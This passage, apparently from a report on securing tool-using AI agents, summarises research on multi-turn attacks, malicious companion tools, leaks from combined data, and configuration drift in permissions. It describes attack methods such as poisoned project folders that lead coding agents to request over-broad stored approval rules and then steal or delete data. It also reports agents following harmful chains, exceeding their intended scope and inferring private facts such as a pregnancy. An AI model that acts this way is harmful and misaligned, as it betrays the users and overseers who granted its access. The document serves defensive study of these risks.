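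The chains may also contribute less to the average success rate of 91.2% than it first appears. On 390 of the cases, the researchers compared the full attack with a single message that asked for the same harmful outcome without any build-up. The full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time and the single message 72.8%. The difference of 22 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the build-up, because the full attack also had up to three turns to succeed. Much of the average success rate seems to come from agents' general willingness to do what users ask.

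The attackers in the simulations knew every tool and all the data, which outsiders seldom do. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test on real MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest. GPT-4.1 was the only model tested this way. Attacks with chains prepared in advance succeeded against it 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks improvised from the goal alone. There were only 32 matched tasks, so the difference is between roughly eleven successes and four. All of these figures come from single runs. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged them, and no human checked its verdicts.

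The best defence helped only modestly. A prompt telling the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the first turn, but the rate was back up to 86.7% by the third. ToolShield, which adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, did better over three turns, with a final rate of 78.1% compared with 93.4% for no defence. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defensive prompt did worse by 7 to 10 percentage points, because they tried to argue around it and so gave the agent a reason to be suspicious.

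None of the eight models is recent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested STAC attacks on the newer GPT-5.1. Without a defence, every attack in the main comparison succeeded. A separate breakdown by length gives success rates of 89.7% for attacks of one or two turns and 100% for those of five or more. The main comparison probably included only about 24 attacks, since all its success rates are multiples of 1/24. Still, it shows that the weakness persisted in a later generation of models, although OpenAI has since released newer ones. The paper's own defence, a second model that keeps a running record of risky events, reduced the success rate to 8.3%.

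An attack by the user is most serious when the agent is a confused deputy that can do things the user can't, like the company's assistant with access to HR records. Real attackers have also used harmless-looking steps. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their aims into small, innocent-looking tasks.

### Tools that take data from other tools

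An agent's tools often come from different providers, one of which may be dishonest. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied malicious tools presented as helpers for other tools. For example, a financial news tool accepts only stock market symbols, so a malicious tool is presented as a way to convert company names into symbols, and the agent calls it just before the news tool. In the experiments, agents did this even when the model could supply the symbol without it.

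Once it has a place in the sequence, the malicious tool can steal or corrupt data. The popular agent frameworks don't let one tool read another's results directly, but the model can read all of them. If the malicious tool lists some of that data as an input, the model will often supply it. One of the researchers' tools was described as checking that a location was correctly formatted, but it also listed the user's current address as an input. Another was described as validating financial data, but it raised the stock prices by 10%.

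To test this more widely, the researchers built a scanner called Chord and ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks with large public collections of tools. For each tool, Chord generated a malicious companion and gave an agent five tasks that required the real tool. If the agent used the companion in fewer than three tasks, Chord could revise the companion's description and try again. It inserted a companion alongside at least 75% of the tools. It could steal data from 72% of those tools and corrupt data in 68%, or about 54% and 51% of all 66.

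The researchers call three-quarters of the tools "vulnerable", but the weakness is mostly in how the agent chooses tools and what it passes to them. They also assumed that the malicious tool was already installed, so their results show what could happen after a developer adds a bad tool but don't show how many bad tools are in circulation. Reviewing tools before installation may not help much, because a tool can fetch its description from its maker's server when the agent starts, and the maker can change that description after reviewers have approved a harmless version.

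Suppose the company adds a tool from an outside supplier that is advertised as standardising people's names before a calendar search. The tool requires each person's department and leave status, supposedly to avoid mix-ups. The assistant could take both from the HR records and pass them to the tool, which could send them to its maker. The rule against emailing outside addresses would not prevent this, because the data would leave through the tool's own connection.

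Tools can also leak data through carelessness. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes files as described but also records each file's size in a usage log that its description doesn't mention. The logging might be acceptable for a public project but not for a confidential one, and neither the user nor the model would know about it.

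### Ordinary requests

Adam and colleagues also describe a leak with no attacker and no faulty tool. A user asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an existing one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The configuration file contains a private API key, so the agent publishes the key too. They observed this with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. This leak differs from overreach, in which an agent uses access its task doesn't authorise, because the user asked for both steps.

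This is a single observation, so it doesn't show how often honest requests go wrong. ChainFuzzer, STAC and Chord also provide little evidence on this, because all the tests in ChainFuzzer and STAC include someone trying to cause harm, and Chord always adds a malicious tool. However, an agent that will follow a harmful chain for an attacker has no obvious reason to stop when a careless user asks for the same steps.

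The table compares these cases with the GitHub server that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta.

| Case | Cause | Permissions present | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded patch runs hostile code | Attacker's content | Search the web, download, save files, run files | No permission to run files |
| Agent destroys the only copy of a document | Attacker acting as the user | Compress files, delete files | No permission to delete files |
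| Tool collects the user's address | Malicious tool | Access to the user's location, a tool connected to its maker's server | No outside connection for that tool |
| Agent publishes an API key | Ordinary request | Read another project's files, publish to GitHub | Removing either permission |
| GitHub server exposes private material | Attacker's content | Read public issues, read private repositories, create pull requests | Removing any one of the three |

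In several of these cases, the user needed the same permission that allowed the harm. A user can't apply a patch without running it or share a project without publishing it. Adam and colleagues argue that fixed rules could prevent the API key leak only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the agent's network access, and that users would quickly turn these off to get their work done.

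## How joined data reveals more than any one system holds

An agent can do harm just by answering a question. Suppose a manager asks the company's assistant which team members may need cover in the spring. The assistant finds that one colleague has repeated Tuesday absences in the shared calendar and a long block of leave in the HR records. One of the colleague's calendar entries gives a clinic's address, and the clinic's website lists antenatal appointments on Tuesdays. The assistant tells the manager that the colleague is probably pregnant. The assistant had permission to read each source and no record left the company, but the manager now knows something the colleague had told nobody.

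The closure calculation is a poor tool for catching this because the danger depends on what the records contain, which a list of permissions doesn't show. A reviewer could add a rule that HR records, calendar and web pages together produce "knowledge of a pregnancy", but the rule would fire for every agent with those three permissions, even though the three sources reveal no pregnancy for most employees.

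*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that least privilege must apply to workflows and derived information as well as to individual calls. It also concedes that a more capable assistant derives more facts that no single source contains, so some of the privacy risk comes from the same ability that makes the assistant useful.

### Aggregation and inference

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1980s while designing multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy and show each user only the records their clearance covers. They distinguished aggregation, where a collection is more sensitive than its parts, from inference, where someone deduces a hidden fact from visible ones. A common example of aggregation was an intelligence agency's phone directory, which is secret as a whole even though any single number in it is harmless.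 Deducing a person's pregnancy from other records is an example of inference.

Aggregation and inference overlap, since people usually want a whole directory for what they can deduce from it. But the two require different defences. A cap on how many records a person may read limits aggregation, but it may not prevent an inference, which may need only two records.

Combined query results can reveal facts about one person even when none of them contains an individual record. Suppose an HR system reports sick leave only as totals for groups of ten or more. A user asks for the total for all 40 people in sales and gets 212 days, then asks for the total for everyone in sales except the regional director and gets 187. Both groups are large enough, but subtracting one total from the other shows that the director took 25 days. Researchers call this a tracker attack.

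*Authorization Architectures* compares what agents do to tracker attacks, but notes that tracker attacks assume a fixed set of data and statistical queries. An agent's sources change constantly, come in many formats, and are combined in ordinary language, which makes it much harder to work out in advance which questions are safe.

### Classification by compilation

Under President Barack Obama's order on classified information, published by the Information Security Oversight Office as *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items don't reveal. A large quantity of material is therefore not enough. NASA's regulation, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds that the items must already exist and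 be unclassified.

The same wording appeared in an earlier order. While that order was in force, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilation because the Navy stored and transmitted large volumes of data.

One objection to the rule is that it protects little if an adversary can collect the same items independently, so officials should classify some of the items instead. The objection partly applies to the company's assistant. Every employee can see the calendar, so if its entries alone revealed the pregnancy, censoring the assistant would not stop an attentive colleague from working it out. But few colleagues would read through months of entries, and most can't open the HR records.

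### Linking records and counting bits

Removing names from data doesn't prevent this kind of deduction. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital data on Massachusetts state employees that left out names but included each patient's postal code, birth date and sex. The voter list for the city of Cambridge, which she bought for $20, had the same three details alongside names. Six voters on it had Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postal code. Sweeney could therefore identify his medical record, although neither file connected his name to a diagnosis.

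Information theory gives a way to measure how close a set of facts comes to identifying someone. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a fact true of a fraction p of people supplies log₂(1/p) bits. In a company of 4,096 employees, 12 bits are enough to identify one person, because 2¹² = 4,096.

Suppose a manager pastes an anonymous comment from a staff survey into the assistant and asks what might have prompted it. The comment mentions the writer's department, site, and a week when they were away.

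| Fact | Share of employees | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 4,096 |
| Department | 1 in 16 | 4 | 256 |
| Site | 1 in 8 | 3 | 32 |
| Absent in a given week | 1 in 32 | 5 | 1 |

The department and site in the HR records leave 32 candidates, and the absence shown in the calendar leaves 128 by itself. Neither system alone identifies the writer, but the assistant can read both.

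Adding the bits assumes that the facts are independent. Here, that means one in eight people in the department works at that site, as in the company as a whole, and one in 32 of those was away. If the whole department works at one site, knowing the site adds nothing, so the total falls to 9 bits and eight candidates remain. If flu kept half of the department's 32 people at the site at home, the absence supplies 1 bit instead of 5, and 16 candidates remain. The sum can also be too low. If only eight of the department's 256 people work at that site, the site supplies 5 bits instead of 3, and eight candidates remain before anyone looks at the calendar.

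Even with independent facts, 12 bits identify one person only on average. Suppose each of the 32 candidates had a separate 1 in 32 chance of being away. The complaint's writer was away, so the match is unique only if the other 31 were all at work, which has a probability of (31/32)³¹, or about 37%. Adding a fact that is true of one person in 128, worth 7 bits, would raise the chance of a unique match to about 99%. A manager may not need that much certainty, because someone who has narrowed a complaint down to two people can often guess which one wrote it.

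### Matching records without a shared key

Sweeney had to notice that two files shared three columns. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents can find such matches from plain instructions. They repeated a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. The agent received 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few of one user's ratings, with the stars and dates randomly changed, and had to find that user among the histories.

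OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right person 99.0% of the time when given eight ratings, compared with 98.8% for the original hand-built method. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and the older method 60.2% at its better setting. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, with large differences between samples, so agents aren't always better at matching. The more important change is probably that an expert no longer has to design the attack.

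Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents match records when nobody asks them to. They gave each agent two tables of ten records, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, GPT-5's rate rose to 85%. Two tables of ten records make only 100 possible pairs, so these results show how readily agents match people but not how accurately they would match them among thousands of employees.

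Agents can also identify people from free text, which older matching methods handled badly. The researchers gave a Gemini agent with web access 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It also identified six scientists from redacted interviews about their use of AI, partly by matching descriptions of their methods to published papers. The researchers had chosen search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate for ordinary users. But calendar titles and leave notes contain similar clues.

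### How copies lose their access rules

The HR system can block the wrong person from opening a record, but it can't control what the assistant writes about that record elsewhere. If the assistant puts "cover needed from March, maternity" in a shared calendar entry, every employee can read it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a test of how agents share personal data, measures leaks separately for each tool because they often concentrate in tickets, notifications, shared notes and handovers between teams. It counts the agent's opportunities to pass each tool information that the tool should not receive, and how many of them the agent took.

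Search indexes create another kind of copy. To let an agent search by meaning, software converts each passage of a document into a list of numbers called a vector and stores it in a separate database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that attackers can reconstruct the approximate content from the vectors, even if the database doesn't hold the text, and can sometimes tell whether a particular document is in the index. Access rules on the original document don't protect its vectors, so the index needs its own rules. Some products make this easier, such as pgvector, an extension to the PostgreSQL database that lets the database's ordinary permissions apply to the vectors.

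Many agents also save facts from earlier conversations, and the record of which user each fact belongs to can be lost. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents this fault in one memory system. A user, Alice, writes that she is meeting Mallory at the Whitebridge. A background process extracts this fact and saves it with the owner field blank. The system treats blank entries as shared, so every user can retrieve the fact. The fix was one line of code that copies the owner from the original message to the extracted fact. The same fault can recur at any step that creates a new record without noting which user it is acting for.

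Under the government classification order that ISOO publishes, anyone who writes a new document from classified sources must carry the sources' markings forward. If there are several sources, the writer must list them all and apply the longest period of secrecy among them. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents' memory, in which each memory records its sources and may be used only where all of them may be used. If the owner later finds that a source was malicious and revokes it, everything derived from it also becomes invalid.

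*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) applies a related test to database results that an agent has saved, checking whether the person asking could have produced the result themselves. It reports that the check takes less than a microsecond and a whole retrieval at most 13.8 microseconds, but the method needs four to eight times as much storage. The paper claims that no current memory system tracks how its contents were derived, but ClawMMU does. The paper's guarantee covers only named database columns with reasonably complete logs, and it excludes inference.

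Rules of this kind would stop the assistant from repeating HR data to someone who can't open the HR records, but not from joining sources that the reader is allowed to see separately. If a manager is allowed to read both the leave dates and the calendar, the rules would let the assistant infer from them that a colleague is pregnant and tell the manager. The rules can also be too strict. If the assistant takes the names for a lunch invitation from the HR system, the invitation would count as HR data, and the team could not receive it unless somebody approved an exception.

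### Experiments on combining harmless fragments

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies an attacker who questions several agents, each holding one harmless table. In one example, the tables link customer numbers to names, to purchases and to insurance claims. Together they suggest that John, who bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The researchers used 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless targets. Qwen3-32B played the attacker and received a correct plan for each scenario, so the results approximate a worst case.

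With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, defending agents that ran on Qwen3-32B stopped the attacker in 31.1% of sensitive cases, and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1%. The attacker succeeded in the other 68.9% and 65.9%, the same rates at which harmless requests succeeded, so these agents showed no sign of distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. Agents on GPT-5 stopped the attacker in 70.5% of sensitive cases.

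Patil and colleagues then told each agent to estimate what the questioner already knew and might be trying to learn. This raised the blocking rate to between 89% and 97%, but fewer harmless requests succeeded. In another defence, the agents pooled their records of the conversation and voted on whether to answer, and a single objection blocked the answer. This stopped 86% to 90% of the attacks and let through 66% to 70% of the harmless requests.

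The researchers conclude that pooling gives the best balance, but the evidence for this is thin. Pooling has the highest average of the two success rates only on Gemini. On Qwen3-32B, a single agent voting several times scored 78.7%, against 78.4% for pooling. On GPT-5, an agent that kept a history of the questions scored 78.0%, against 77.2% for pooling. All of these defences also gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations, which somebody at a real company would have to write.

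When a company uses a single assistant, that assistant can collect all the fragments itself while doing legitimate tasks. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 artificial cases to test this. In each case, two to five tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. The user's task requires all of those results but not the conclusion. In one case, an agent had to check whether two records matched. One record contained a coded marker and the other explained the code. GPT-5.4 reported only that the records matched, while Qwen3-32B added that the marker referred to custody and a court outcome.

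Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of them. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five. This may be because the agents had to read every result to do the task, so more results gave them more to report, even if the conclusion should have been harder to reach.

The researchers designed every case to contain a secret and put all the pieces in front of the agent, so the 88.6% is not an estimate of how often office assistants leak. Language models made the final decisions about what counted as a leak, although human reviewers who checked a 30% sample agreed with the model judge about 90% of the time. The result does show that an agent's success at a task is almost no indication of whether it will keep a secret. Four of the models also ran with extended reasoning, and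 in 11% of those runs the secret appeared in the visible reasoning but not in the answer, so a company that logs this reasoning may store secrets that no user saw.

Fragments can also reach outsiders through an agent's web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine private company documents with public web pages. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020, then includes the figure 15% in a search for something else. Someone who sees only the searches can guess that the chain's traffic grew by 15%. An attacker with access to the search provider's logs can do this without planting hidden instructions.

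A small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks. Training it only to do the tasks better raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised the leak rate to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty for searches that leaked something, either alone or together with earlier ones, and the leak rate fell to 6.5% while the success rate stayed almost the same. The model still searched more than it had before training, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches instead of 42.9%. These figures assume an observer who sees every search for one task in order. They also depend on the judge. On a sample of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, while the usual judge found them in 7.3%.

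The table compares the main defences. Each pair of figures gives the rate without the defence and then with it.

| Test and model | Defence | Private fact revealed | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estimate the questioner's aims | 65.9% → 3.4% | 65.9% → 52.9% |
| Patil and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pool records and vote | 65.9% → 10.1% | 65.9% → 69.7% |
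| Qiao and colleagues, four models with reasoning | Prompt to report only what the task needs | 81.4% → 69.8% | 97.9% → 94.2% |
| Qiao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Training on safe and unsafe answers | 78.4% → 64.8% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
| Gurung and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Training with a privacy penalty | 34.0% → 6.5% | 48.7% → 58.1% |
| Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5, ordinary request | Prompt against identifying people | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
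| Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5, request to find a named person | Prompt against identifying people | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

A prompt worked well for Ko and colleagues but poorly for Qiao and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. "Do not identify anyone" is a clear instruction, but an agent told to report only what the task needs must first recognise that a conclusion is sensitive, whether it concerns health, money, a job search or a criminal record. A company would want its assistant to refuse some of the lost work in the last row.

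### The Chinese Wall model

A company could limit what an agent reads based on what it has already read, instead of relying on the agent's discretion. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned a rule from financial firms into a model of this kind. Under the rule, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. The model puts each client's files in a dataset and groups the datasets of competing clients into a conflict class. An analyst may open any dataset at first. After reading Oil Company A's files, they can still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. The system enforces this by keeping a table of who has read what.

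Brewer and Nash's second rule forbids users to write to one dataset while they can read confidential data in another. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. Without the rule, the first could copy Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, where the second could read it. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that the rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argues that the problem comes from treating a person and the programs they run as the same thing. If the two are separate, the wall can apply to the person while each program has narrower rights to read and write.

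The model would suit the company's assistant poorly if each connected system counted as one dataset. If HR records and the calendar were in the same conflict class, an employee who asked about their leave balance could never use the assistant to check the calendar again, and the lunch request would be impossible. Each dataset also belongs to only one class, so if HR records conflict with both the calendar and web pages, all three must share a class. The assistant then couldn't combine the calendar with a restaurant's opening hours either.

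Smaller datasets would work better. The lunch request needs the team's names but not their leave entries, so the company could treat only leave entries and attendance patterns as conflicting. But the HR system has no setting narrower than "read", so the company would have to add a filter in front of it.

The company would also have to decide whose reads to record. The assistant reaches the HR system through a service account, and if the table tracked that account, one employee's question would restrict everyone else. If it tracked each session, an employee could get around the wall by starting a new one. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule follow the human user, because otherwise anyone could use different programs to reach both sides of the wall. The assistant would therefore have to pass on the employee's identity with every request, and retrieving a fact from its memory would have to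 count as reading the original source.

Even then, the wall would not prevent every inference. Brewer and Nash let everyone read "sanitized" data, which has the clients' identities removed, and they assume that nobody can work those identities out. They acknowledge that this requires enough data to hide each client, but they set the problem of inference aside. The anonymous staff survey would count as sanitized data, so the wall would let the assistant read it alongside the HR records and identify the employee who wrote the comment.

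## How an agent's configuration moves away from what was approved

A Chinese Wall, a rule against outside email or a filter on HR records protects the company only while it stays in place. Configuration drift is the difference between the baseline, which the company reviewed and approved, and the configuration in force later. It includes access that an agent gains without review, such as to a new database, and restrictions that weaken. Weakened restrictions are easier to miss. If an administrator lets the company's assistant write to outside addresses, its list of permissions may read "send email" both before and after the change.

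A change that the company reviews and records updates the baseline, so it isn't drift, even if the reviewers made a mistake. An agent can lose access by accident, but somebody usually notices because the agent stops doing its job. Nobody has the same reason to report an agent that can do too much, so access tends to grow. In Spera's model, gaining permissions can move an agent closer to an unsafe combination but never further away.

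System administrators talked about configuration drift long before companies had AI agents. Suppose a company sets up fifty identical web servers. An engineer fixes an urgent fault on one by hand, and another installs a newer program on three more. A year later the servers differ in ways nobody wrote down, and an update that works on most breaks the rest. In 1993 Mark Burgess, a physicist at the University of Oslo, wrote CFEngine, a program that takes a description of how each machine should be set up and repeatedly corrects any departure from it. Later tools such as Puppet and Terraform also start from a written description of the intended state.

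Such a description is harder to write for an agent because some of what determines its behaviour is outside the company's control, including a model that another firm updates and tool descriptions on other firms' servers.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

The simplest cause of drift is a temporary permission that nobody withdraws. A finance team might let an agent read the payroll database during an audit. When the audit ends, the agent carries on with its other work and still has access to the database. Nobody is prompted to remove the permission because it causes no errors.

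Agents can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. According to the report, many of these agents had access to company systems through credentials that nobody removed, but it gives no figure. In a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders by Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, some respondents reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them left the organisation.

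An agent can also inherit old permissions from its user. Suppose an employee moves from payroll to sales and keeps access to the payroll folder because nobody removed it. Any agent that runs under the employee's account can then open the folder. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes IT leaders who rely on a user's existing permissions to limit an agent, even though the user may have accumulated those permissions over years.

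When an agent works through a user's account, its access can change without anyone reconfiguring the agent. The company's assistant reaches the calendar and email through the account of the employee using it. If that employee becomes a manager in March and gains access to the directors' calendars, the assistant gains it on the same day. The baseline is still correct, because it records that the assistant uses the employee's account.

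New connections are a third source of drift, especially when separate teams approve them. For example, a customer support team might connect an agent to its ticket system, and the marketing team might later connect the same agent to a newsletter service. Support would check who may read tickets and marketing would check who may send newsletters, but neither might consider whether a customer's complaint could end up in a newsletter. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for agents' access was divided among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and that some organisations could not name an owner.

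A list of approved connections helps only if someone maintains it. According to Cequence Security, 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction. Among those that keep an approved list, 49% have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits it. In Delinea's finance survey, 46% of respondents said they continuously monitor the risk from access that accumulates across applications.

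### Stored approvals

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer, can gain access through their users' answers to permission prompts. The harness, the software that carries out the model's actions, restricts the agent to part of the computer, called a sandbox, and prompts the user for permission before the agent acts outside it. To avoid repeated prompts, the user can allow all later commands of the same kind. One click might allow every command that begins with "curl", a program that transfers data over a network. The user may only have wanted to download a file, but the stored rule could also let the agent upload files to an outside address.

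As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had manually set up at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The paper describes the mechanism with sets. Let A be the set of actions the agent may take without asking, which includes everything the sandbox allows and everything that matches a stored rule. A new rule r enlarges this set to A ∪ M(r), where M(r) is the set of actions r matches. The harness checks only whether an action is in the set, not the agent's reason for taking it. A rule the user approved for one download therefore permits every later command that matches it, until somebody deletes the rule.

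Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They used OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each test, a user asked for something routine, such as running the code in a project folder. An attacker had altered the folder's contents but could not change the agent's settings directly.

The first stage measured whether the agent would ask for a stored rule broad enough to permit a harmful action unrelated to its task. The second stage assumed the user had agreed and measured whether the agent then completed the harmful action without triggering another prompt. Each of the four configurations was tested on 25 cases, five each for unauthorised reading, data theft, deleting files, downloading files and changing settings.

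| Agent and model | Agent requested a sufficient rule | Harm completed after approval | Harmful action matched the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 25 | 17 | 13 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 of 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 9 of 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 58 of 100 | 47 | 33 |

When the project folder was unaltered, no agent asked for a sufficient rule in any case. A blunt hidden instruction to request the rule worked in 32 of the 100 cases, and it matched the researchers' own method against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules the agents requested also tended to permit much more than one harmful action. Yang and colleagues wrote 20 test actions for each kind of harm, and an automated judge found that the rules would have allowed 56.9% of them.

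The attack succeeded in 47 of the 58 eligible cases (81%), which is the paper's main result. This figure overstates how much the stored rules contributed, because in 14 of the 47 successes, including all three with Sonnet 5, the agent reached the harmful goal by some other permitted means and may not have needed the new rule. The attackers could also rehearse on a copy of the same agent and revise their work until it succeeded. The 58% rate in the first stage therefore applies to persistent attackers who know which agent and model the victim uses.

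No real users took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would agree to these requests, but one vendor reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many might. The results are also weak evidence about drift without an attacker. Many developers store rules during ordinary work, and nobody has measured how broad those rules are.

### Changes behind an unchanged permission

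An agent can stop matching what a company approved even if its permissions never change. One reason is that whoever runs an MCP server can change a tool's code or description at any time. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported on an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service. The first fifteen versions sent email as advertised, but the next also sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address.

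A careful review of any earlier version would have found nothing malicious. If the company's assistant used a tool like this, the restriction to colleagues might not help, because the tool would add the extra address after the model's chosen recipients had passed the check.

Edits to an agent's prompt can remove restrictions too. For example, the assistant's standing instructions might forbid it to identify people in anonymous data, and someone who wants shorter replies might rewrite the instructions and leave that line out. When Ko and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 on ordinary requests, a prompt with this kind of restriction prevented most identifications, so losing the line could remove most of the protection. The company would see no change in the assistant's permissions, because the restriction was only in the prompt.

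Replacing the model can have a similar effect. The two Claude configurations in the table above use the same harness, yet the attack led to harm in 13 of 25 cases with Haiku 4.5 and in 3 of 25 with Sonnet 5. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Haiku 4.5, perhaps to save money, would keep the same permissions but might end up with an agent much easier to mislead. The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases. Newer models also won't always do better. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the dangerous rules almost equally often.

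An agent's memory changes more often than its prompts or model because the agent writes to it while working. A manager arranging cover might sensibly tell the assistant to include the reason for each absence. If the assistant saves this as a general preference that no administrator sees, it could add medical reasons to a message about a team lunch two months later.

Finally, the data can become more sensitive. The HR team approved read access when the records held job titles, reporting lines and leave dates. If the team later starts attaching medical certificates to the leave entries, the same permission lets the agent read those too. This isn't strictly configuration drift, because the settings still match the baseline, and comparing the two would not reveal the problem. The effect is the same, though, because the agent can now read data that the team didn't consider when it approved access.

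### Six months with the company's assistant

Suppose the company approves its assistant in January with the original four permissions, one of which lets it email only colleagues. The company also restricts the assistant to a fixed list of web addresses, so that it can't send data out through web requests. Some of the listed pages, such as restaurant reviews, still contain text written by strangers.

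| Month | Change | Reason | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | HR team lets the service account read pay records | Employees have questions during the annual pay review | The review ended, but the access stayed |
| March | Office administrators connect an in-house room-booking tool | The assistant can now find a room as well as a date | They checked only who may book rooms |
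| April | IT replaces the model | The new one costs less | Nobody repeated the original tests |
| May | HR team attaches medical certificates to leave entries | It wants to keep all leave documents together | No setting changed |
| June | Mail administrators let the assistant email any address | An office move involves several outside firms | The move took three weeks, but the rule was still in force in July |

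Until the end of May, an outsider could not use the assistant to steal HR records by email, because the assistant could write only to colleagues. The June change lets it send data outside the organization, which was the one missing part of the lethal trifecta, so the closure now includes theft by an outsider.

The June change would have made theft by email possible even without the other four. Reversing it would remove that danger, but reversing the other four would not. The earlier changes still matter because they increase the damage a thief could do. With January's configuration, a thief could at worst have obtained reporting lines and leave dates, but by July the assistant can also read salaries and medical certificates.

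The mail administrators had good reasons for the change, which was small within their own system. They may not have known about the medical certificates, and the HR team may not have heard about the office move.

An expiry date would have limited the exposure to three weeks, although the combination was just as dangerous during the move as after it. Allowing only the addresses of the firms involved would have shut out most attackers, but the assistant could still have sent those firms data by mistake. If the company reviews the assistant's settings once a year, it will find the forgotten rule the following January, about seven months after the administrators made the change.

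### What companies say about their own agents

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* contains the largest of the recent surveys on these problems. The respondents were 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that use AI (Delinea, 2026). Delinea commissioned the research, and its products control the kind of access the survey covers.

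Help Net Security reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, leave credentials active until an audit, or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. The figure doesn't measure how much unneeded access remains. Continuing access can also be intentional. The company's assistant answers questions about leave every day, so its connection to the HR system is supposed to last between sessions.

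Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* also reports the survey's finding that, in about half of cases, organisations let an agent act with the rights of the person who launched it. It adds that 34% of the IT respondents said the most recent grant of access to an AI tool came from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval. Only 36% could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Without that record, an administrator who finds an odd permission can't easily ask whether anyone still needs it.

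In the past year, 87% of the IT leaders knew or suspected that an AI tool or agent had gone beyond its intended scope with sensitive data. About three-quarters of them had confirmed it. These figures don't measure drift, because an agent can exceed its intended scope even when its permissions are exactly as approved.

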